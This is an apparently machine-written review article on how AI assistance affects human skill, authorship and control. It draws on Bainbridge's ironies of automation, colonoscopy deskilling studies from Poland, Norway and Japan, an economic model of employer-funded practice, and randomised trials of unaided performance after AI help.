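# Human agency and the preservation of scientific and creative capacity under advanced AI: the safeguards proposed

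## What could be lost when AI does the work

Human agency is people's capacity to form their own goals and judgements and to act on them effectively. AI systems now do a growing share of research, writing and professional work. People in medicine, mathematics, the arts and law have begun to ask what happens to their agency when AI does the work through which they used to exercise it. Some worry that people will lose their skills or never develop them, while others expect people to keep their skills but have nowhere to use them. The safeguards they propose range from practising without AI to legal duties of supervision.

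As of December 2026, AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal with little human involvement, write code, analyse data and draft papers. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) notes that AI matches or beats doctors on some tests of diagnosis. AI has also produced major results on famous open problems in mathematics. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists work from a single month on four of the Clay Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis.

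### Four things a person can lose

Someone who works alongside advanced AI can lose skill, contribution, authorship or control. Skill is the ability to do the task. Contribution means that the person's work makes a difference to the field. Authorship means being the source of the work and getting credit for it, and control means being able to direct the process or stop it. These four usually occur together, so a hypothetical case helps to distinguish them.

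Ilse, a soil microbiologist, has had an AI system do the statistics for her experiments for five years. She still picks the questions, the ideas in her papers are her own, colleagues build on them, and she can halt an analysis whenever she likes. When the system is down one week, she finds that she can no longer fit the models herself, but that skill is all she has lost.

A scientist could keep up her statistics, do all her work without AI, and still lose her contribution to her field. Suppose a company's AI publishes an answer to every question on her list a few months before she gets to it. She can still do the work, write careful papers of her own, and run her laboratory as she pleases, but the field would look the same without her.

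Suppose an AI working with a researcher, Ilse, comes up with the hypothesis that explains a puzzling result. Ilse set the problem, rejected two faulty versions that a less expert person would have accepted, and could have stopped the project. The work would not have been sound without her, but the idea is not hers, and she would have to say so in the paper to be honest. Authorship can also fail when an AI reproduces Ilse's idea from her published work and nobody cites her.

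Finally, her institute installs an agent that chooses and orders each new experiment, following a research plan that she wrote and will publish under her name. It sends her a request for approval every few minutes. She could do any of the work herself, and other laboratories use the results. But she cannot read the requests as fast as they arrive, and the institute has given her no way to switch the agent off. She therefore lacks control of the work. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without an AI gaining it, and that human control comes in degrees.

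People had little need to distinguish these four goods while one activity supplied them all. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Matt Baker says that his colleagues long used some of their aims (new theorems, human understanding, enjoyment, the training of students) as proxies for others without thinking through the differences. Some losses are also noticed sooner than others. In *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026) point out that a teacher notices at once when an essay stops being evidence of what a student knows, but the student's failure to learn by writing it may stay hidden for years.

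### How skills fade, fail to form or form wrongly

Much of the vocabulary for lost skill comes from medical education. A review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), defines three failures:

- **Deskilling** is the loss of a skill that a person already had, because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice.
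- **Never-skilling** is the failure to acquire a skill, because AI did the tasks through which people normally learn it.
- **Mis-skilling** is learning an AI's errors or biases as if they were correct practice.

Ilse forgot her statistics, which is deskilling. A doctoral student who joined her laboratory after the system arrived and never fitted a model is an example of never-skilling. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) gives similar examples: a junior researcher who delegates the reading of past work may not develop a judgement of the field, and one who delegates the planning of experiments may not learn what makes evidence decisive. If the system handles outliers wrongly and the student copies it, that is mis-skilling, which, according to Greengrass, can happen at any stage of a career.

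Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling call for different evidence. To show deskilling, a researcher needs to measure the same person's performance without AI before and after a period of using it. With never-skilling there is no earlier skill to measure, so the researcher has to compare people who learned with AI to people who learned without it. Mis-skilling is the hardest to detect because the person can still do the task, and does it confidently. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw none, and their confidence stopped tracking whether they were right. This would count as mis-skilling only if the error also persisted afterwards.

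Cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool, underlies all three. It is very old and often harmless. Sailors went from reading the stars by eye to using the sextant, and then to satellites. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah holds in *The Age of De-Skilling* (2025) that individual virtuosity declined at each such step while overall performance rose. Offloading can even help learning, by freeing attention for the harder part of a problem. Losing a skill is therefore not in itself a harm, and anyone who proposes a safeguard has to say which skills matter. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) proposes protecting a class of fundamental skills and leaving the rest to tools such as the pocket calculator. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* draws the line between routine retrieval and clinical reasoning itself. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva,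 Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) object less to deskilling than to "unstructured delegation", in which people hand over evaluation as well as labour and nobody has settled what they should keep.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Greengrass describes two common forms. In an error of omission, a doctor misses a problem because no alert appeared. In an error of commission, the doctor abandons a correct judgement because of wrong advice. Automation bias is easy to confuse with deskilling, but it occurs only while the AI is on and can affect a fully skilled person when busy, whereas deskilling shows when the AI is off. Some findings could reflect either automation bias or a lack of skill. Abdulnour and colleagues mention a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed erroneous AI answers to clinical scenarios, but the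 figure alone is not enough to tell whether they knew too little or trusted the AI too much.

People expect AI to erode workers' capabilities mostly when it assists them rather than when it takes over their tasks. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) sorted 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong with AI agents at work, all of them imagined risks, not recorded incidents. Erosion of capability made up 21.3% of the scenarios, and 97% of those cases involved AI that assists a worker.

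### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The argument that links declining skill to declining control comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

She begins with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and inefficient, and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

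Automation takes away the practice that operators need to take over. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may have become a novice again. People also recall best the knowledge they use often, and they develop knowledge of how a plant behaves only through use and feedback, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Operators of an automated plant are also less aware of its current state. People who ran a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to step in during an emergency doesn't have that time.

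The cases left to the operator are also harder than the ones the machine handles. When an operator has to take over a plant manually, something is probably wrong with it, and the usual actions will not work. The job then requires someone who is more skilled than average and has less to attend to, but the operator on duty has had less practice and is busier because they must also fix their own clumsy corrections.

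Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Experiments on vigilance found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. More fundamentally, if a plant uses a computer because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, then a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task".

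She also described never-skilling, though she didn't use the word. The people monitoring automated plants in her day had once run them by hand and still relied on those skills, which later generations could not be expected to have. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest spending on training. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that was impossible, practice on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies. Machines should fail in obvious ways. Where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

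Bainbridge based this argument on other people's studies of operators and pilots, and did not test the whole chain. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed published cases and found the same ironies, but could not measure how common they are. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their examples, which resemble Ilse's last predicament, users approve one request after another until they stop reading, and experienced programmers assume an agent will follow its stated plan.

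It is less clear how far Bainbridge's argument applies to science and art. Much of it depends on time pressure, and Bainbridge herself concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers without it. A referee with a month to read a proof is better placed than an operator who has to respond within a minute. Her point that skills decline with disuse does not depend on speed. The argument also assumes that the machine sometimes fails in ways a person can fix. Where shutting down is simple and inexpensive, she advised letting the machine shut itself down.

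### Instrumental and final reasons

One practical reason to preserve human capacity is that people must be able to check AI and take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents can take costly or irreversible actions and that no test before release can cover every sequence of steps, so a competent person has to supervise while the system runs. Appiah describes some abilities as reserves, which people seldom need but must have when things go wrong. The US Naval Academy, for example, brought back basic celestial navigation because an enemy might jam GPS. Most sailors will never use it, and a fleet may need only a few who can. Appiah also offers a counterargument, that the relevant comparison may be between people with AI and people without it, and those with AI may do better even if their own skills have declined a little.

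A final argument is that understanding and creative work are valuable in themselves, so understanding why a theorem is true, or composing a song, is worthwhile even if a machine could supply the theorem or the song sooner. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour draw on the philosopher Gwen Bradford, for whom an achievement consists of both a product and the difficult process that competently leads to it. They also use Bernard Suits's example that a climber who uses ropes has still climbed the mountain, while someone who takes a helicopter to the summit has not. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, counts understanding, clarity and judgement, as well as results, among the things mathematics produces. Factory workers have also valued doing the work themselves. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the night shift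 switched the process back to manual unless managers were present.

People who hold what Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour call an output-oriented account reject the final reason. They value a practice only for what it produces, so if an AI produces something equally good, they see no loss in the missing human activity. That leaves only instrumental reasons.

Each reason supports a different amount of preservation. A few well-trained experts might satisfy the instrumental reason even if almost everybody else gave up understanding and creating. A world full of amateurs who prove old theorems for pleasure would keep much of what matters under the final reason, but might have nobody who could find a mistake in an AI's new proof.

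### Who has to act

Safeguards differ in who must carry them out: the user, the designer of the tool, the profession, the AI company or the state.

Users can decide to attempt a task before they ask the AI, or to do part of it themselves. Tsim and colleagues focus on this decision because policies for a whole class of students do not affect it. But learners judge themselves badly. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which 95 to 98% overestimated their performance. Mitchell and colleagues add that oversight already falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the means to do it.

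Designers can make a tool pause at important steps, show what is uncertain, or leave the final judgement open. Greengrass's proposal for diagnostic software does all three and adds periodic checks of how the doctor performs without AI. The proposal rests on the idea that the thinking a doctor still does while using AI predicts how well that doctor performs without it, a hypothesis Greengrass sets out for testing.

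Professions, including their universities, hospitals and journals, control training and credit. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests withholding AI tools from trainees until they reach basic competence. The Leiden Declaration proposes that journals and societies set disclosure rules and hold human authors responsible for correctness. But professions may not protect everything equally. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour predict that institutions will first repair the losses their evaluators notice. For example, a university that replaces essays with oral examinations regains evidence of what students know, but its students still lose practice in building a written argument.

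AI companies choose what to train their systems on, which results to release and how to announce them. The Leiden Declaration asks industrial collaborations to meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another, and concedes that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including the power to override them or disregard their output. Mitchell and colleagues criticize such rules for listing what an overseer must be able to do while barely addressing whether a person realistically can. Theorists of meaningful human control require more than formal approval. They hold that the system must respond to human reasons, and that someone who understands it must be answerable for what it does.

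## Colonoscopy and doctors' detection rates after AI was introduced

Colonoscopy has a regular measure of unaided work that could reveal deskilling, which most professions lack. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a flexible camera through the large bowel, looks for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards, so hospitals treat the rate as a sign of how well a doctor examines the bowel.

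During a colonoscopy, detection software marks suspected growths on the screen, while the doctor steers the camera and decides what to remove. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which the software raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. They studied how well doctors who use the software detect growths when it is off.

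### The fall in four Polish centres

Four Polish centres introduced the AI software at the end of 2021 as part of a larger trial. After that, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so whether a patient had AI depended on the date of the examination. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

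Before the change, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). That is about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations (95% confidence interval 16 to 105). The researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms (such as bleeding or weight loss) and for differences between doctors. With these adjustments, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the change (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

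Other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that could be due to chance. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, and the doctors found six cancers before AI was introduced and eight after. If they were missing more growths than before, the extra ones were probably small.

### Did AI cause it?

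All the doctors in the study got the software, so there was no control group, and anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the detection rate. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that busier and more tired doctors might have missed more growths. The rise probably overstates the extra work, since the count leaves out the screening examinations that the added colonoscopies replaced.

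The suspension may also have changed the mix of patients. The later group included more men and more people under sedation, which would normally raise the detection rate, but it was also slightly younger, which would lower it. Statistical adjustment can account for age and sex, but can do little about the reason for the examination, which was unknown for 37% of patients. The researchers also had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back, which might have shown whether the doctors were rushing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

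In the same three months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients. That rate was higher than the 22.4% without AI, but lower than the 28.4% before AI was introduced, although the second difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues think that exposure to AI had lowered the doctors' own performance. They add that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups could have been affected in the same way. But detection would also have dropped both with and without AI if the patients of early 2022 had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

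The fall was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, the detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

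Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes moved less across the image when the software was on. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who wrote to the journal about the Polish study, take this to mean that doctors wait for the software's marks and stop searching for themselves. A doctor who has stopped searching could presumably start again after a reminder, whereas one who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma would need retraining.

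### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Two larger studies found no fall in detection rates. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers, including second author Yuichi Mori, who had also worked on the Polish study, measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, that final rate was no different from their starting rate.

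Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Both results could be right if the effect wears off after doctors stop using AI. That would fit a change of habit better than a loss of ability.

The Norwegian result is weaker evidence against deskilling than it first appears. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The measure also counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so it would miss a decline in finding smaller ones. The inexperienced doctors reached the last phase about two years after joining the study, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

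The Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. A single hospital put detection software in half its examination rooms, and its doctors worked both with and without AI for three years, much as the Polish doctors did. The researchers analysed 4,712 examinations. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software was introduced kept improving in the rooms without it, and the others showed no significant change. If alternating between working with and without AI makes doctors worse at finding adenomas, it should have done so here too.

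This study had no unexposed doctors either, and doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. The editorial published with it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that developers of the software were on the research team. It also wrongly describes the fall in detection rates in the Polish study as greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 were highly experienced. Okumura's group was more cautious in its 2026 response to critics, *Reply to Henry and East*, writing that studies of deskilling differ too much in their periods, populations and methods for firm conclusions.

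In a December 2025 reply to letters about their study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said they had designed it to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. The original paper had suggested randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with and without AI in random order. For now, a drop in unaided detection during periods when doctors also use AI is plausible but unproven, and there is less reason to believe that any drop would last.

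### Practice, testing and learning unaided first

Several doctors have proposed safeguards for colonoscopy, but nobody has shown that any particular safeguard works. Mori said in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* in June 2026 that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest regular periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. They don't regard every lost skill as a harm, since a doctor who no longer has to watch every frame may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and think it becomes unsafe only when a hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing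 or wrong. Levartovsky and Kopylov want AI-off sessions for trainees in particular.

The Polish centres were already doing something close to the proposal that doctors regularly work without AI. After the software arrived, they did 648 of their 1,382 examinations (47%) without it. If AI did cause the fall in detection rates, working without it about half the time was not enough to prevent one. The Japanese doctors had a similar mix of examinations with and without AI, and their detection rates did not fall. Neither group did deliberate practice, in which someone sets a goal and tells the doctor what they missed, so the stronger form of the proposal remains untested.

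Practising without AI on patients may also lower detection rates. In the Polish centres, the rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, a difference of 29 patients in every 1,000. The true effect could be smaller, since Budzyń and his co-authors note that many observational studies found no benefit from the software. Practising on simulators would avoid the problem.

The second proposal is to test unaided performance regularly. Van de Sande and colleagues would have hospitals record detection rates with and without AI separately. This would take little extra work, because many hospitals already collect the data, but it works better for a department than for a single doctor. By a standard calculation, one doctor would need roughly 800 unaided examinations before AI and another 800 after it for an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. All 19 doctors in the Polish study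 together performed fewer than 800 examinations without AI in either period.

There is also some doubt about what the detection rate measures once doctors use AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter by Henry and East, points out that doctors in the Japanese data found 31 invasive cancers without the software and 16 with it. Henry and East suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's group replied that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, so software that mostly helps with small, subtle growths would have made little difference to finding them. They attributed the gap to unmeasured differences between patients. Both sides agree that nobody yet knows whether finding more adenomas with AI prevents more cancer. A hospital that audits only the detection rate could therefore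 miss a change in the quality of its doctors' work.

A third safeguard is to learn the task unaided before using AI. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommends this in a position statement by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2025), *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, which puts basic competence in standard endoscopy first, followed by training in AI and continuous monitoring of performance. The recommendations came from a formal expert consensus process, and Levartovsky and Kopylov say that the evidence behind such guidelines is scarce. Tsim and colleagues would decide task by task. They class some tasks as "non-negotiable", to be learned from human teachers, because the tasks need judgement that AI cannot replicate or because learners would lose too much if the tasks were automated.

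Making trainees wait for AI could withhold it from the doctors whose patients benefit most, to prevent a failure of learning that nobody has yet demonstrated in colonoscopy. In Norway, only the inexperienced doctors found more with AI, and Pedersen and colleagues conclude that hospitals should give the software to trainees first. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, though they compared only six people. Randomised trials in other kinds of work give more reason to worry about learners.

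### Pilots and manual flying

Aviation has used the same safeguard for longer. Since 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, so that they keep the skill. Budzyń and his co-authors defend their colonoscopy result by citing *Flying the Needles*, a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, as evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. That evidence supports the regulator's concern about lost skills, but supporting its advice would require a trial that assigns some pilots to extra manual flying and shows that they later cope better when the automation fails.

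Even good evidence from pilots would apply only partly to doctors. Flying by hand is a physical skill, and the instruments immediately show the pilot each deviation from the path. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually gets no feedback, so an hour of colonoscopy without AI may teach less than an hour of flying by hand. A pilot can also choose a calm day to practise and switch the autopilot back on, whereas a doctor practising without AI may miss something in a patient who will not be examined again for years.

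### When it pays an employer to keep people in practice

If the AI does a job better than a worker, giving the worker practice costs the employer money. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why an employer would pay for it. In the model, an employer has a worker who is less good at a task than the AI. In each of two periods the AI either works or fails, and when it fails the worker has to do the task alone. The employer chooses how much of the work to route through the worker, which the paper calls engagement and measures from 0 to 1.

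Engagement lowers output now, because the worker does the task less well than the AI would. In return it maintains the worker's skill, which fades when the AI does everything. The level of engagement at which skill neither grows nor fades is

*h* = γ / (γ + φπ)

where γ is the speed at which skill fades, φ is the speed at which the worker learns and π is the probability that the AI fails. A more reliable AI gives the worker fewer chances to practise alone, so the worker needs more engagement to stay level. With the values that Singh and colleagues use in an illustration (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), an AI that fails 45% of the time requires an engagement of 0.57. If it fails 5% of the time, the figure rises to 0.92. This is Bainbridge's irony in a formula.

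The employer's willingness to pay for practice moves in the opposite direction. A worker's skill earns the employer something in the second period only if the AI fails, so practice is worth funding when the expected output from that skill exceeds the output lost today plus the higher wage a more skilled worker will command. In the same illustration, an employer stops paying for practice if it expects the AI to fail less than about 10% of the time in the second period. The AI's quality when it works doesn't affect this decision, because the worker's skill doesn't matter then.

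An employer who pays for practice wants workers just skilled enough to take over. The least skilled workers therefore get the most practice, because they have the most to learn and their wages rise least. Workers already above that level get none, and the employer lets their skill fade.

Worker mobility can reverse this. If two employers pay the same standard wage and workers can choose between them, workers will prefer the job that builds more valuable skills, so an employer can attract them by offering practice. This works best on skilled workers who are close to the AI's level, because extra skill adds most to their future pay. Practice can then shift from the least skilled workers to the most skilled. But workers who leave take their skills with them, and if workers care only weakly about what a job teaches them, employers provide less practice than they would without mobility. Even two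 identical employers can behave differently, with one training workers and the other hiring from the shared pool.

Mobility also changes the effect of better AI. In the model, workers learn from the gap between their own work and the AI's, so a more capable AI gives employers more skill to offer and leads them to offer more practice. Greater reliability can increase or reduce the practice they offer. It makes a fallback less necessary, but it also changes how much workers can learn, and they can learn most when the AI usually works but sometimes fails.

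These results depend on assumptions that Singh and colleagues did not test. They assume that skills fade without practice, citing the Polish study as one reason to think so. They also assume that workers who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill without practice, which would exclude many veteran doctors from the problem. Finally, they assume that everyone knows when the AI has failed, but detection software more often fails by leaving an adenoma unmarked. The patient then depends on a doctor who is still searching although the AI appears to be working. An employer who counts only breakdowns will undervalue that doctor's skill. The employer may also never bear the cost of a missed adenoma, which can take years to become a cancer, so hospitals deciding for themselves would probably pay for less practice than their patients would want.

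## Controlled trials of AI help and later unaided work

Something other than AI may have changed the doctors' detection rates in the colonoscopy studies. Randomised trials address this problem by assigning access to AI by chance, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average. Since 2023, several research teams have had some people do a task with AI and others without it, then measured everyone's unaided performance on a similar task. Most participants were learning something, so these trials bear more on never-skilling than on deskilling.

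### Removing the assistant without warning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three online experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In the first, 354 people worked on fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant running OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got a correct reply straight away. After 12 problems the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

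The second experiment repeated the first with 667 people and some corrections to the design. The third gave 201 people reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. In all three, people who had used AI solved fewer of the final problems.

| Experiment | People analysed (AI / no AI) | Final problems solved (AI / no AI) | Final problems skipped (AI / no AI) |
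|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 185 / 122 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, corrected design | 308 / 277 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading | 85 / 83 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. To make sure that everyone could do basic fractions, the researchers left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass this filter by copying from the AI. Together with an attention check, it removed 41 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 people with it, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when the AI was removed, in case the disappearance itself was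 distracting. With these changes, the gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked participants who had AI how they had used it. Most (61%) had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it at all. Those who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, almost the same rates as among people who never had AI.

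That comparison is less reliable than the main result because participants chose how to use the assistant. The three groups had scored about equally on the easy problems at the start, but the people who ignored the AI solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group, although neither group used help at any point. This difference is probably due to the kind of person who chooses to ignore the AI, and similar self-selection could explain some of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

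Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons people gave up sooner after using AI. Once an assistant has solved problems in seconds, working at a normal pace may feel slow and laborious. People who haven't struggled through problems alone also don't find out what they can do, so they may abandon a problem they could have solved. The experiments did not test either explanation.

Lack of practice, rather than lost persistence, could explain some of the results. One of the three final fraction problems repeated an earlier one. People in the control group had worked through it, and those who got it wrong had seen the correct solution. Someone who had pasted in the AI's answer had not worked through the problem or seen the correct solution. The evidence for lost persistence therefore comes mainly from the skip rates, which differed clearly between the groups in the first and third experiments but not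 in the second. Participants also had nothing to gain by continuing, and students with an exam to pass might have tried harder.

### Six ways of using AI to learn a programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Tamkin works at the AI company Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant running GPT-4o that could write all the code if they asked, while the rest had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

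The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, and Anthropic's summary of the trial gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. But 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points, which fits the figure of about 65% for the control group in the summary's chart. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code), the skill a programmer most needs to check an AI's work.

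The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time it saved. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group had been clearly faster, but the others had lost time on Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so Shen and Tamkin gave everyone syntax hints in the main trial. They do not claim that AI fails to speed up programming in general, and Anthropic expects larger savings on familiar or repetitive work.

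Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
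| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts, wrote the code and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Began with questions, ended by handing over all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeated AI debugging | Kept asking the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People in the first three groups scored about as well as people without AI. Two of these groups had let the assistant write code, but all three had put effort into understanding how Trio works. The conceptual group also ran into many errors and resolved them alone. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned this way too, since its typical member met three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Some Trio errors appear when a programmer has misunderstood a central idea of the library, so fixing one means learning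 the idea.

The people who used AI for debugging were the slowest and scored the lowest, which suggests that spending time on a task isn't enough to learn from it. Participants who copied the AI's code by hand did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it.

These groups were very small, though, and the highest score comes from two people. The participants also chose their own approach, and a programmer who stops to ask why some code works might have learned more anyway. Anthropic says the analysis does not establish that the patterns caused the differences in learning. To find out, researchers would have to assign people to different ways of using AI.

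### A tutor that gives hints

A trial in a Turkish high school had already done something similar, in an early test of whether changing the design of an AI tool could protect learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), first released as the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the trial, which involved nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and students practised on a set of problems and then took an exam without notes or computers. The researchers assigned each class to practise with course materials alone, with an ordinary chatbot (GPT Base) or with a tutor (GPT Tutor). Both AI tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and looked the same to students, but they had different instructions.

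One practice problem asked for the equation of the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. A student who asked GPT Base for the answer would usually get it. GPT Tutor was instructed to ask first what the student had done and where they were stuck. If they had made no progress, it was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. Teachers had also supplied common mistakes, such as reading the slope as 2 because that is the number in front of *x*. If a student did this, GPT Tutor would point out that the equation was not yet in a form that shows the slope. It could give the next step if necessary, but never the full solution. If a student offered the right answer without guidance, it asked for an explanation.

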